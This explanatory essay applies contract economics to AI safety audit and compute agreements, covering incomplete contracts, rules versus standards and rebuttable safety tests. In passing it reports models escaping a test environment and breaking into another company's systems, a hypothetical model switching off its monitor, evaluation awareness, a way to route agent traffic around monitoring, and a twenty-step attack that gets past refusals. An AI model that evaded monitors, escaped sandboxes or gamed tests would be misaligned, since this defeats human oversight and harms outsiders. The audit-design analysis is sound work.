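# Contracts for third-party AI safety audits and computing capacity when model capabilities are uncertain

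## What these agreements cover and why they leave gaps

Companies that develop advanced AI models, such as Anthropic and OpenAI, sign two kinds of contract with outside organisations. Under an evaluation agreement, an evaluator tests a developer's models or checks the developer's claims about their safety. An evaluator that judges the developer against a stated standard is called an auditor. Under a compute agreement, a compute provider supplies the chips, data centres or cloud capacity on which the developer trains and runs its models.

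The parties to both audit and computing capacity contracts sign while many of the models covered are still in training or do not yet exist, and nobody can fully describe what those models will be able to do. Economists and lawyers have long studied contracts with this problem, mostly those involving research laboratories, employees and suppliers, and much of their vocabulary applies here.

### What each side gives

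In an evaluation agreement, the developer gives the evaluator access in return for findings, and there may be no payment. METR, a nonprofit that tests the most capable models, has taken part in most of the engagements made public so far. It states in *Featured Research*, a list of its publications, that it accepts no compensation for this work, although developers have given it access and tokens, the units in which they meter use of their models.

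Evaluators' access varies widely. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) surveyed practice as of December 2025 and found that most evaluators had only the access an ordinary user has. Embedded evaluators, by contrast, work inside the developer with access close to an employee's. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) recommends that agreements for such work settle access rights, security and information handling, the evaluator's independence, and legal protection for good-faith testing. The parties also have to agree how long the work lasts, what the evaluator may publish, and who is told about a serious finding.

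In a compute agreement, a developer pays a provider for computing capacity. The developer typically commits to a quantity for a set period, often under a take-or-pay term, which requires it to pay for a minimum amount even if it uses less. It also accepts the provider's rules on what customers may run. The provider promises delivery dates and a level of service, and keeps some power to suspend customers who break its rules.

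| Subject | Evaluation agreement | Compute agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Main exchange | Access in return for findings | Capacity in return for payment and promises about use |
| Quantity and time | Systems, staff and records in scope; length and timing of the work | Amount of capacity, delivery dates, length of commitment, minimum payment |
| Conduct | Security rules, limits on copying, disclosure of conflicts of interest | Permitted uses, security duties, level of service |
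| Information | Confidentiality, publication, the developer's right to redact | Confidentiality, records of use |
| Surprises | Requests for more access, escalation of serious findings | Suspension, events outside either side's control |
| Legal risk | Protection for good-faith testing, response to court orders for documents | Warranties, limits on liability, termination |

Few outsiders have read signed evaluation contracts. Brundage and colleagues note that evaluators and developers typically work under custom, confidential terms. The evaluation column therefore describes what parties have disclosed and what researchers recommend more than a settled form of contract. Evaluators also have their own rules. For example, METR sorts what it learns from developers into six levels of confidentiality, from public to siloed within the organisation (*How we protect confidential information*, 2026).

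### Fixed terms, open standards and discretion

A fixed term is one the parties settle at signing, such as a price, a date, or a list of systems the evaluator may inspect. It is easy to apply but can turn out wrong. In the summer of 2026, METR and another research group, Redwood Research, went to OpenAI to investigate an incident in which its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. They had planned two days on site. According to Charnock and colleagues, the work took six because OpenAI agreed to further visits so the evaluators could clear up questions and fix limitations in early versions of their report. If OpenAI had refused, the fixed term would have ended the inquiry with those questions unanswered.

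An open standard is a term whose specific meaning is decided only when someone has to apply it. Examples include "reasonable care," "adequate safeguards," and a promise to grant whatever further access proves necessary for the assessment. Such wording is also common outside AI. In *Incomplete Contracts*, a survey of the economic theory, Tirole (1999) cites American utility commissions, whose mandate is to set "just and reasonable" rates for electricity or telephone service. The mandate does not list the circumstances that would make a rate unjust.

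Contracts often give one party discretion, the power to decide what an open standard requires in a given case. Tirole, following the economist Herbert Simon, defines a decision right as the right to choose from an allowed set of decisions. A provider that may suspend a customer for "unsafe use" has discretion in this sense. Anthropic also has it under its arrangement with METR, where it can require narrowly defined redactions but, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, cannot veto findings on risks.

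A contract can influence effort by settling who has the right to decide, even when the parties cannot write down what the effort should produce, according to *Oliver Hart and Bengt Holmström* (2016), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' explanation of that year's economics prize. The Academy gives the example of a company that hires a researcher to invent a technology. Neither can specify the invention beforehand, and a court may be unable to judge its quality afterwards, so payment by results works poorly. They can still agree on who will own the invention. A researcher who owns it can bargain over its price and so has reason to make it good, but also some reason to make it useful to other buyers. A salaried employee has no such bargaining power, because the company can use the invention freely.

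Discretion creates a risk of opportunism, which means using a gap, a private fact or a discretionary power to take value that the other party did not agree to give. Tirole gives the example of a research unit that produces an invention worth 100 to its customer, under a contract that promises the unit 80 for any technology the customer accepts. The customer turns the invention down, pretending that the unit has found nothing useful. Both know the invention is valuable, so they renegotiate, and if they split the gain equally, the customer pays only 50. If the contract price were 30, the unit could instead offer something useless, force a refusal, and then sell the real invention for 50. A compute provider with the power to suspend "unsafe" customers could similarly use that power to renegotiate when the market price of its capacity rises.

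These agreements are what economists call incomplete contracts. Tirole concedes that the literature has no clear definition of the term. Here it means a contract in which the parties have not set out what each must do in every situation that matters. By that definition, every real contract is incomplete to some degree. Rinehart (2025), in *Will AI Agents Make The Perfect Contract?*, cautions against treating this as a fault, because courts can enforce an incomplete contract and it may be the best one available to the parties.

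### What the parties can see and what a court can establish

Suppose an evaluation agreement requires a developer to withhold any model that shows "seriously dangerous behaviour" in testing. The evaluator gives the model an office task fifty times while a program monitors it, and in three of the runs the model switches the monitoring program off. The evaluator's staff and the developer's safety team read the same transcripts and agree on what happened. Two weeks later the developer releases the model anyway, and the evaluator sues.

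Because the judge did not see the test, the evaluator has to show that the transcripts are genuine, that the released model is the one it tested, that its instructions did not invite the behaviour, and that three runs in fifty count as serious. Repeating the test may give a different result because a model's output varies by chance, and the developer may have since replaced the tested version. The developer may also argue that the model recognised the exercise as a test and would behave differently in real use, though the developer cannot prove this either.

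That last argument would be plausible. Charnock and colleagues cite measurements showing that the rate at which OpenAI's o3 mentioned that it was being evaluated rose from 2% to over 20% during one phase of training.

The behaviour in this example is observable, because both parties know of it, but not verifiable, because neither can prove it to a court or an arbitrator. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences separates two obstacles. An action may be visible to both sides but hard to describe in advance, and a court may be unable to confirm an action even when the parties have described and observed it. The gap between what the parties know and what they can prove is wide in AI evaluation because the developer usually holds the evidence. At OpenAI, the METR and Redwood investigators had the company's consent but could not query the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure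 data. Even a court that can order a company to produce records cannot order a fresh run of a model that nobody kept.

The parties could tie the duty to something a judge can check. For example, the developer could agree to wait thirty days before release once the evaluator gives written notice of a dangerous result. A letter and its date are easy to prove. The clause protects the evaluator against opportunism by the developer, but it also lets the evaluator decide when the thirty days begin, and a careless or hostile evaluator could use that discretion to delay a harmless release.

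### Four sources of gaps

Tirole lists the three reasons economists usually give for gaps in contracts: the parties did not foresee the situation, writing a term for it would have cost too much, or a court could not have established the facts. A fourth reason, seen in commercial practice, is that the parties preferred vague wording. Uncertainty about what models can do strengthens all four.

The most obvious reason for these gaps is lack of foresight. Tirole remarks that he agreed to give his own lecture before he had thought it through, and that he had no precise definition of what a proper lecture would contain. His point is that parties to a research contract foresee that something useful may turn up but cannot describe it. Developers and evaluators are in much the same position, because they know the next model will have new abilities but sign the contract before those abilities appear.

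An evaluator also cannot always name beforehand what it will need to inspect. In March 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring systems. One flaw that came to light was that changing a single software setting relabelled an AI agent's traffic and routed it around the monitoring. Charnock and colleagues report that METR judged some of the weaknesses would have been "highly non-obvious" without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. An access list written before that visit could easily have left out the system that mattered.

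Listing every relevant ability in a contract would be expensive even if the parties could foresee them all. Whether a model can carry out a cyberattack, for example, depends on the instructions it gets, the tools and permissions it has, the software built around it, and how much computing it may use on each attempt. With four sets of tools, three computing budgets and five versions of a model, a single ability already needs sixty entries. Charnock and colleagues suggest standard templates so that the parties do not have to draft each agreement from scratch, but these would help less with the list of abilities than with the common clauses. Given the cost of drafting, the parties may sensibly leave the list incomplete.

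Proof can be even harder than in the courtroom example, because sometimes only one side can observe the facts. An agreement may call for a new review whenever a model's capabilities jump or the developer gives its agents wider permissions. Charnock and colleagues point out that many such events are visible only inside the developer, so the evaluator depends on the developer to report them accurately and on time. Detailed records may not solve this problem. Rinehart, writing about contracts that AI agents might negotiate, doubts that data logs, model weights or plain-language explanations would meet legal standards of proof. This is a policy writer's forecast, not a court ruling, but it matters to anyone who plans to use a transcript as evidence.

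Some of the gaps are deliberate, which tends to surprise people outside commercial law. Even billion-dollar contracts contain phrases such as "best efforts" and "good faith", and Rinehart observes that the imprecision is often intentional. Both sides of these agreements can have reasons to be vague. A developer may be reluctant to write down which dangerous abilities it expects from its next model, since a court could later compel disclosure of the document. An evaluator may not want to publish a list of its tests, because the developer could then prepare for exactly those. Brundage and colleagues accordingly want auditors to be free to adjust methods and scope as issues emerge, and want audit criteria protected against gaming. Sometimes the parties disagree about what would count as too dangerous, and vague wording lets them sign before they have settled it.

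### The pace of change against the length of a contract

How much these gaps matter depends on how much model capabilities change while a contract is in force. The best recent measurement comes from inside Anthropic. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR worked there from 12 August to 29 October 2026, with access to data on training, computing and the results of unreleased models. One of METR's measures was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into a single number. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that since October 2025 this number has risen at an estimated 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

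At that pace, a two-year agreement would span nearly four years of progress at the old rate, or between three and about five and a half years at the ends of the interval. This assumes that the pace holds, which nobody can promise. METR's wider estimate, for well-defined tasks, was a rough doubling, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR also warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the real gain. Naam argues more broadly in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmark trends run well ahead of what AI does in real research work.

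METR's estimate of the acceleration was higher than the 1.7 times in Anthropic's published documentation for a model called Haiku 5.5 because METR included models that Anthropic had not yet released, Infobae reports. An outsider who relied on the public figure when negotiating a contract would have started from a lower estimate than Anthropic's own data supported.

Models changed even within that single engagement. The Indian Express lists three unreleased models that finished training in July, in August–September and in September–October. The last two periods fall almost entirely within METR's eleven weeks on site. An evaluator whose agreement covered only the models available on the first day would have had no right to examine those that finished training later.

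Models also change after training as developers adjust the software around them, and Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. The early on-site evaluations were short enough to limit this problem, but Anthropic has since committed to giving evaluators ongoing access. Large compute commitments commonly run for several years, and in that time the developer could replace every model it had in mind when it signed.

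## How precise a safety term should be

A developer and an evaluator must define in their contract what makes a model safe enough to release, even when they expect several new models during the agreement. They can use a fixed term, such as a named test with a pass mark, or an open one, such as "adequate safeguards". Legal economists call the first a rule and the second a standard. Most of their work concerns statutes and ordinary commercial contracts, but the costs they compare also arise with safety terms.

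### When a term gets its content

A contract can fix a safety term in advance without making it detailed. Kaplow separates when a term gets its content from how finely it distinguishes between cases, both in *Rules Versus Standards* (1992) and in *General Characteristics of Rules* (2012). "The model must refuse 98% of the requests in Schedule A" is fixed in advance but has hardly any detail. An arbitrator who later applies "adequate safeguards" might weigh the kind of user, the tools the model can reach and the harm at stake, and end up with a much more detailed requirement.

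Kaplow compares rules and standards by the cost of working out what they require. Whoever writes a rule has to work this out in advance, but only once. Under a standard, each person subject to it has to predict what a court would require, and the court has to work it out in each dispute. Rules are therefore more economical for conduct that recurs often in much the same form, and standards for conduct that is rare or varied. Kaplow adds that people are more likely to comply with a rule when they can learn what it requires at little expense.

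A private contract gains less from this economy of scale than a statute does, since a clause that binds one developer and one evaluator may apply once or never. The shared templates that Charnock and colleagues propose would help by spreading the cost of writing a good test over many agreements. Kaplow's analysis also assumes that everyone knows what compliance costs. A developer usually knows this far better than the evaluator. Under a standard, it can exaggerate the cost of a safeguard to argue that nobody could reasonably expect it, while a fixed term leaves little room for that argument.

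### Paying to draft or paying to argue

*Anticipating Litigation in Contract Design* (Scott and Triantis, 2006) applies the distinction to contracts. Front-end costs come from foreseeing situations, bargaining over them and drafting terms for them. Back-end costs come from proving and arguing a case once a dispute arises. The parties pay front-end costs for every situation they write down but back-end costs only for the one that occurs, and they may avoid even those by settling.

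A court judges performance using what Scott and Triantis call proxies, facts that stand in for the thing the contract is about. If a contract requires a component weighing ten pounds, the parties have already chosen the proxy, and the court only has to decide whose evidence about the weight to believe. If the contract requires "merchantable" quality, the court must first decide how much the component's weight matters. The parties must therefore decide whether to choose the proxy themselves when they draft the contract or leave the choice to a court later.

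Scott and Triantis discuss two American cases that illustrate the costs. In *Bloor v. Falstaff Brewing* (1978), Falstaff had bought the distribution network of another brewer, Ballantine, and owed the seller 50 cents for each barrel it sold over six years. It had also promised its "best efforts" to keep sales high. When the seller sued, the judge measured those efforts against the sales of two comparable brewers, Rheingold and Schaefer. The parties had spent nothing on choosing this comparison beforehand, but they had to argue about it in court.

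In *Eastern Air Lines v. Gulf Oil* (1975), the airline and its supplier had tied the price of jet fuel to a published price for one type of crude oil. After government regulation in the 1970s, the published price no longer followed the market, and the court declined to choose a substitute. A contract that names a safety benchmark could fail the same way once every new model scores near the maximum.

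Scott and Triantis recommend a fixed term when what the parties know at signing matters more than later events. They recommend an open standard when the right proxy depends on those events, especially if the uncertainty is resolved before performance is due. By that reasoning, an open standard suits the decision to release a model, because the developer then has the finished model and its test results. It suits security during training less well, because the developer must pay to protect the model before it knows how dangerous the model will be. A court that later knows the danger may judge the developer's decision by its outcome.

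A standard can be worth including in a contract even if the court that applies it is unreliable. In one of Scott and Triantis's examples, a seller saves $200 by using an ordinary finish instead of a premium one, and owes $400 if the court finds a breach. Suppose the court finds a breach 75% of the time when the seller cheats and less than 25% of the time when the seller performs. Cheating then adds more than $200 to the seller's expected damages, so performing is cheaper. Similarly, if damages were $10 million and an adjudicator erred 20% of the time in each direction, a developer would have reason to spend up to $6 million on a required safeguard.

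The analysis assumes that both parties have the same information and that disputes end in litigation. Audit agreements fit neither assumption well, because the developer holds most of the evidence and would rather not expose its trade secrets at a trial. Still, in a database of 24,965 contracts that Scott and Triantis consulted, 53% had terms using the word "reasonable" and 17% had "best efforts" terms.

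### Why detail runs out

Even parties who want a fixed term for everything eventually leave gaps. In *Rigidity, Discretion, and the Costs of Writing Contracts*, Battigalli and Maggi (2002) derive two kinds of gap from the cost of describing circumstances and behaviour. A contract is rigid if its duties do not vary enough with circumstances, as when it prescribes one test for every future model. It leaves discretion, in their sense, if it does not describe the required behaviour closely enough, as when it says only that the developer must test.

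In a long relationship, the parties can also put off the decision. Battigalli and Maggi (2008) model this in *Costly contracting in a long-term relationship*, where the parties can contract again at any point and the cost of writing a contract is proportional to its detail. They can write a contingent clause now or a simpler contract when the occasion arises. An evaluator and a developer who meet before each release have the same choice, but if they wait, the developer may have a launch date to defend.

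In *Contractibility Design*, Corrao, Flynn and Sastry (2025) study how detailed a contract should be when detail is costly. In their model, a buyer hires an agent who privately knows how productive he is and can supply any level of effort within a range. The buyer offers a menu of promised effort levels, with a payment for each. The buyer also designs a system of evidence for proving breaches, and bears a cost for every pair of effort levels that the evidence can distinguish. An arbitrator rules for the agent unless the buyer proves a breach, in which case the agent faces a fine large enough to deter him.

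How detailed the contract should be depends on when the buyer pays. If the buyer pays at the drafting stage, the best contract has a limited number of tiers, and any effort within a tier satisfies it. Corrao and colleagues call this a coarse contract. A coarse contract is optimal however small the drafting cost, even though perfect detail would have a finite price. If the buyer pays only for evidence about what the agent did, the best contract distinguishes infinitely many levels, except where the buyer would want every agent at the very bottom or top of the range. If the buyer pays both kinds of cost, the best contract again has a limited number of tiers, given some conditions on the buyer's payoff.

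When a drafter adds a new tier halfway between two neighbouring ones, the contract must separate every level in the upper half of the gap from every level in the lower half, so the cost is proportional to the square of the gap. The benefit is proportional to the cube of the gap, because the contract already asked each agent for something close to the ideal. Halving the gap therefore cuts the cost of the next tier to a quarter and its benefit to an eighth, and after enough halvings the tier costs more than it adds. Evidence costs, by contrast, depend on how often agents choose each level, so they shrink at the same rate as the benefit.

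Corrao and colleagues also derive an upper limit on the number of tiers. The limit depends on how sharply the value of the deal curves as the agent's effort rises, and on how that value differs between agents. It does not depend on how steeply the value rises with effort, which they call the stakes, and they offer this as a reason why billion-dollar contracts can be as vague as small ones. But if every value in the deal rose tenfold while drafting costs stayed the same, the variable part of the limit would also rise tenfold. A larger contract can therefore justify more detail, though never complete detail. Their paper is a working paper and has not been peer reviewed.

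A tier in this model also differs from an open standard such as "adequate safeguards". The contract permits everything inside a tier because no court adds requirements later, whereas an arbitrator applying the standard can find a safeguard inadequate even if no clause mentions it. The model explains why a list of safety tests has to end somewhere, but it does not settle whether a standard should cover the rest.

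### A worked comparison

Suppose a situation that matters for safety arises during the contract with probability p. Drafting a fixed term for it costs D. If the situation arises, the term fits it badly with probability m, in which case the parties lose L. The expected cost of the fixed term is D + pmL.

An open standard costs almost nothing to draft. But if the situation arises, the parties pay A for someone to adjudicate, and that person misapplies the standard with probability e, which also costs L. The expected cost of the standard is p(A + eL).

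This example uses illustrative values of D = 0.2, A = 2 and L = 10, in millions of dollars, with e = 0.2 and p = 0.1. The open standard costs 0.1 × (2 + 0.2 × 10) = 0.40. If the chance m that the fixed term fits badly is 5%, the fixed term costs 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.05 × 10 = 0.25 and is the better choice. If m is 50%, it costs 0.70 and the standard is better. The two cost the same when m is 20%.

In general, the fixed term is cheaper when m is less than e + (A − D/p)/L, where D/p is the drafting cost per occasion on which the parties need the term. With these numbers, D/p equals the adjudication cost A, so the two cancel out and the choice depends only on whether the test or the adjudicator is wrong more often.

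The standard does better in rarer situations. At p = 0.02, it costs 0.08, while the fixed term costs 0.2 even if it fits perfectly. Cheaper drafting would favor the fixed term. Rinehart suggests that AI systems could draft contracts and generate clauses for unusual cases at negligible extra cost. If that cut D to 0.05, the fixed term would remain cheaper until m reached 0.35. But an AI system may still write a test that fits the next model badly.

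As the loss L grows, (A − D/p)/L shrinks towards zero, so the costs of drafting and adjudication matter less to the comparison. Parties guarding against a disaster should therefore worry less about legal fees than about whether the test they write today or an adjudicator's later decision is more likely to be wrong.

The model treats every mistake as equally harmful, although releasing a dangerous AI system and delaying a harmless one do very different damage. It also takes m as given, but a developer raises m if it trains its system to pass the listed test without making it safer.

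### A fixed term that a party can rebut

The parties can combine the two forms. Scott and Triantis suggest naming a specific proxy and letting the court replace it if it fails. In the jet fuel case, adding the words "any other appropriate index" might have been enough. The law of evidence has a similar device, the presumption. If a shipper proves that goods were in good condition when they left with carrier A and damaged when they arrived with carrier B, the court presumes that the damage happened in carrier B's hands unless carrier B proves otherwise.

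A safety term can use the same device. Passing the listed test counts as adequate unless a party proves that the test does not fit the model. The parties still pay to draft the test, but they pay for adjudication only when the test fits badly. The expected cost is D + pm(A + eL), which is 0.22 when m is 0.05 and 0.40 when m is 0.5.

This form costs less than a plain fixed term whenever adjudicating a bad fit costs less than tolerating it, as it does here (4 versus 10). It also costs less than the open standard when m is below 0.5, and the same when m is 0.5. Above 0.5, the parties would do better to use the open standard and save the cost of writing the test.

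These figures exclude challenges to a test that fits, which a party might bring opportunistically, hoping for a mistaken ruling. Let c be the share of cases with a well-fitting test in which a party brings such a challenge. If these challenges cost as much to decide as justified ones and are decided wrongly as often, they add pc(1 − m)(A + eL) to the expected cost.

| Form of the term (cost in $ million) | m = 0.05 | m = 0.2 | m = 0.5 |
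|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed term | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| Open standard | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Rebuttable test, no opportunistic challenges | 0.22 | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| Rebuttable test, c = 10% | 0.26 | 0.31 | 0.42 |
| Rebuttable test, c = 100% | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The right to rebut a test is most useful when the test is moderately reliable. When the test is reliable, at m = 0.05, this right saves only 0.03 compared with a plain fixed term, and opportunistic challenges in about 8% of the cases where the test fits wipe out that saving. At m = 0.2, it takes challenges in 37.5% of those cases to wipe out the saving. At m = 0.5, the rebuttable test has no advantage over the open standard even without opportunistic challenges, so any such challenge makes it the more expensive of the two.

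Whether a party brings a hopeless challenge depends on what it stands to gain. If each side pays half the $2 million cost and the adjudicator is wrong a fifth of the time, such a challenge pays off only when winning is worth more than $5 million. If the loser pays everything, winning must be worth more than $8 million. Even the higher threshold may not deter a developer whose model has failed the test shortly before a major launch. Keeping the failed result in force until the adjudicator decides would at least stop the developer from releasing the model in the meantime.

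The parties can also decide who must prove what. Scott and Triantis found burden-of-proof clauses in many contracts, including a 1998 technology licence that assigned the burden of proving exceptions to confidentiality. They found no direct authority on whether courts must respect such clauses, but expected courts to enforce reasonable ones.

A heavy burden of proof discourages weak challenges but also defeats some good ones, particularly when the evaluator brings the challenge and the developer has the records. The contract could give the evaluator something easier to prove. For example, if the evaluator shows that the developer has given the model new tools since the parties wrote the test, the contract would presume that the test no longer fits unless the developer proves otherwise. Scott and Triantis note that a presumption is usually justified because the proven fact is a good sign of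 the presumed one, or because the other party knows more about the presumed fact. Both reasons could apply here.

The parties may not want even a well-designed right of challenge if other people would suffer most of the harm. Suppose that $8 million of the $10 million loss falls on outsiders. Counting only their own losses, adjudicating a bad fit would cost the parties $2.4 million, including the risk of error, while leaving it alone would cost them $2 million. They would therefore prefer the plain fixed term, even though the rebuttable test is cheaper when everyone's losses are counted.

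### One safety duty in three drafts

Consider a duty to prevent a new model from helping users carry out cyberattacks. The parties could write it in any of these ways:

- **Listed test:** The developer may release the model if it refuses at least 196 of the 200 requests in Schedule A.
- **Open standard:** The developer must maintain adequate safeguards against the use of the model in cyberattacks.
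- **Rebuttable test:** The developer must maintain adequate safeguards against the use of the model in cyberattacks. Safeguards that pass the Schedule A test count as adequate unless a party proves that the test does not measure this risk for the model in question.

Six months after signing, the developer produces a model that can browse the web and run programs. It refuses 198 of the 200 requests, each of which asks for help with an attack in a single message. The evaluator then gets the model to carry out a complete attack by dividing the work into twenty harmless-looking steps.

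Under the listed test, the developer may release the model. American courts often infer that the parties meant to exclude whatever a list does not mention, and Scott and Triantis think courts should not add a standard that commercial parties left out. The developer might also have trained the model on the 200 requests. Scott and Triantis quote the economist Canice Prendergast on a similar problem in baseball. Teams avoid paying for each home run, because players would then try for home runs when the team needed something else. Bonuses more often reward selection for the All-Star team, which depends on a judgement of the player's overall performance.

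An open standard makes this kind of gaming harder. A developer that cannot tell which proxy an arbitrator will choose has more reason to improve the safeguards themselves, although it may also spend money trying to predict the arbitrator's choice. In this dispute, the evaluator would present the twenty-step attack, and the developer would present its 198 refusals and perhaps evidence that the same attack works on its competitors' models.

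The arbitrator should be wary of that last comparison. Scott and Triantis approve of the benchmark in the Falstaff case because Rheingold and Schaefer made and distributed their own beer, so no per-barrel royalty weakened their incentive to sell more. Competing AI developers, however, are under much the same pressure to release as the developer in the dispute. If they all have weak safeguards, matching them is little evidence that the developer's own safeguards are adequate.

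Under the rebuttable test, the evaluator only has to prove that single-message requests do not measure the danger of a multi-step attack. The arbitrator can then decide what safeguards would be adequate for this model. For a duty like this one, the rebuttable test is the best of the three drafts, as long as opportunistic challenges stay uncommon. The listed test alone is enough for simpler matters, such as whether the developer delivered a test report on time.

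Courts often read general words in light of the examples beside them. In a 1984 Missouri case, a lease allowed the landlord to end it "for good cause" and listed examples such as unpaid rent and serious damage to the premises. The appeals court held that keeping a dog in breach of the lease was not good cause. An arbitrator might likewise read "adequate safeguards" as covering only single-message requests, because the listed test contains only those. The parties can reduce that risk by writing that adequate safeguards include, but are not limited to, those that the test measures.

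They should also set an expiry date for the presumption. Suppose the chance of a bad fit is 5% at signing and rises by five percentage points each quarter as the models change. With the costs used above, a plain fixed term loses its advantage over the open standard after nine months. The rebuttable test keeps its advantage for two years and three months, though opportunistic challenges would shorten that period.

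## What unforeseen capabilities do to a contract

Parties who choose between a listed test and an open standard by expected cost need to estimate how often the test will fit a new model badly. They may have no basis for that estimate, and sometimes they cannot even say what the model might do that would make the test useless. Which terms still work depends on what the parties do not know.

### Risk, ambiguity and unawareness

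Under risk, the parties know what could happen and how likely each outcome is. Under ambiguity, they know what could happen but not the odds. Under unawareness, something can happen that neither of them has thought of.

Suppose an evaluator charges a fixed fee to test a developer's next model, and the testing will cost an extra $3 million if the model can break into computer networks. If both sides know that the chance of this is 20%, it is a risk, and the evaluator can add $600,000 to its fee. Risk causes problems only for terms that stay the same whatever happens, such as a duty to run the same ten tests on every model, and the parties can fix those by adding a condition.

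If the parties know only that the chance lies between 5% and 60%, the fair addition is anywhere from $150,000 to $1.8 million. Under such ambiguity, they have no sound basis for setting terms that depend on the odds, such as a fixed price for uncertain work or an insurance premium. A conditional term still works because nobody needs to know the odds to apply it. For example, the developer can promise to pay the $3 million if the model breaks into a test network.

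The parties also cannot write a conditional term for an event that neither has imagined. A contract written for chatbots might cover bad medical advice and leaked personal data but not a model that rents a server and keeps working overnight. An open standard such as "adequate safeguards" can still cover such an event, and so can a duty for the parties to report and discuss whatever they discover.

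### Do surprises make a contract incomplete?

*Incomplete Contracts and Renegotiation* (Hart and Moore, 1988) became a standard account of gaps in contracts. The parties often cannot describe future situations well enough for a court to verify which one occurred, so they make up for some of the gaps by including ways to revise the contract.

Maskin and Tirole (1999), in *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts*, objected that the parties care about events only because events affect their payoffs. A developer that can't imagine its next model's abilities may still be able to put odds on how much money a delay would cost. If so, the parties can agree at signing what each should receive in each case, and fill in the physical details later.

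In the simplest version, a buyer needs a good that neither side can describe yet. Later, the seller describes a good, and the buyer either accepts it and pays the agreed price or rejects it and pays nothing. This gives the seller a strong incentive to offer the good the buyer needs.

Usually the parties also need a way to stop each other from lying about their payoffs. Maskin and Tirole let one party announce what each possible action is worth, and let the other challenge the announcement. Suppose a developer claims a two-week test would cost it $8 million, when the true cost is $3 million. The evaluator challenges, and the developer has to pay a large penalty. The evaluator then offers it a choice between taking the test and paying $5 million to skip it. The developer takes the test, which shows that it exaggerated, because it would have paid to skip a test that cost it $8 million. It owes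 the penalty either way, so it gains nothing by keeping up the lie. If the challenge fails, the evaluator must pay twice the penalty.

The parties would rarely have to go through the full procedure. One of them can propose a single action, and the other can accept it or pay a small fee to start the procedure. Since both can predict how it would end, they settle on the proposal.

Maskin and Tirole prove that, under certain premises, being unable to describe events in advance does not make the parties to a contract worse off. They object that economists had assumed people were rational enough to forecast their payoffs but unable to write a contract that achieves this result. They do not claim that anyone signs such contracts.

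### The premises, tested on a model that gains an ability

If a model gains the ability to break into networks after the parties sign, Maskin and Tirole's theorem applies only if the parties could assign probabilities to their possible payoffs beforehand. A developer might be able to do this for its sales, but doing it for losses from a kind of accident that has never happened is much harder. The proof also assumes that both parties assign the same probabilities. Maskin and Tirole conjecture that the result would hold even if they disagreed, but parties who could not assign any probabilities could not write the contract.

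Both parties must also learn what has happened, but in practice the developer learns first and the evaluator may never learn. Maskin and Tirole conjecture that the theorem also holds with private information, in the sense that describing events in advance would still not help. But an evaluator that does not know about the new ability cannot challenge a false account of it.

A court has to be able to check whether a proposed action is possible. It could check whether the developer can cut the model off from the internet, but it would struggle to decide whether the developer can remove an unforeseen capability by retraining without ruining the rest of the model.

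The proof also needs a fallback that the parties can describe at signing and that is always available. Before release, the developer can withhold the model. Once customers have downloaded it, that option is gone. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can return to the previous version if it has kept a working copy.

Hidden effort causes more trouble. In one of Maskin and Tirole's examples, a worker makes a widget that comes out blue if he worked hard and red if he did not. Hard work makes high quality more likely but does not guarantee it. The customer cares about quality but not colour. If the contract mentions colour, the customer can reward effort directly by paying for blue widgets. If nobody thought of colour at signing, the parties cannot use it later, because it affects neither side's payoff and no challenge can reveal it. Payment then has to depend on quality, so the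 worker bears the risk of bad luck.

Whether a model turns out to be dangerous depends partly on luck as well as on how careful its developer was. Records of which training data the developer checked show how careful it was, but they may not affect the finished model's value to anyone. The parties therefore need to name those records when they sign the contract, even if they cannot name the model's abilities.

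The dispute among economists was mainly about renegotiation. In the procedure above, an evaluator whose challenge fails pays its fine to a third party. The evaluator and the developer would both rather split that money than give it away, and a developer that expects a share has a reason to make even a valid challenge fail. In *Implementation and Renegotiation*, Maskin and Moore (1999) worked out what parties can still achieve when they cannot promise not to renegotiate.

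Maskin and Tirole reply that rational parties could make that promise. They could register the contract publicly and agree that either may collect a large penalty by producing evidence of a second, secret contract. Alternatively, if the parties dislike risk even slightly, the failed challenger can owe the other party a fine of random size, designed to be worth nothing to the recipient but still deter the challenger. Maskin and Tirole accept, however, that being unable to describe events is more likely to matter when renegotiation is possible.

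Banning renegotiation would also be a bad idea in an evaluation agreement. OpenAI renegotiated when it let METR and Redwood stay longer than planned, which gave them time to correct their report.

Hart and Moore answered the critique in *Foundations of Incomplete Contracts* (1999) with a model intended to give incompleteness a rigorous basis. In Maskin and Tirole's account of this line of work, even fully rational parties may do best with no contract in some settings. They add that such models assume the parties are indifferent to risk, which rules out the random fine.

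Other economists dropped the assumption of perfect foresight. Halonen-Akatwijuka and Hart (2013) summarise two examples in *More is Less*. In a 2009 model by Tirole, the parties know they may be missing a better design and can spend money looking for one. They may spend too much, because each fears being in a weak position if the design has to change later. In a 2010 model by Bolton and Faure-Grimaud, the parties put off thinking about unlikely events and agree in advance on who will decide, particularly when their interests are aligned. Developers and evaluators have the same reasons to postpone, but their interests often conflict, so it matters more who decides.

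The theorem also leaves out losses to people outside the contract. For evaluation agreements, this omission and the evaluator's lack of information seem more serious than the difficulty of describing future abilities, and listing more abilities in the contract would fix neither problem.

### Why flexible terms cause quarrels

Parties can gain from adjusting a contract and still resent the result. *Contracts as Reference Points* (Hart and Moore, 2008) distinguishes performance within the letter of a contract, which a court can enforce, from performance within its spirit, which a court cannot. For example, a judge can determine whether a wedding caterer delivered food but not whether the cake was good. In the paper's theory, people perform in full when they get what they feel entitled to and hold something back when they do not, which Hart and Moore call "shading".

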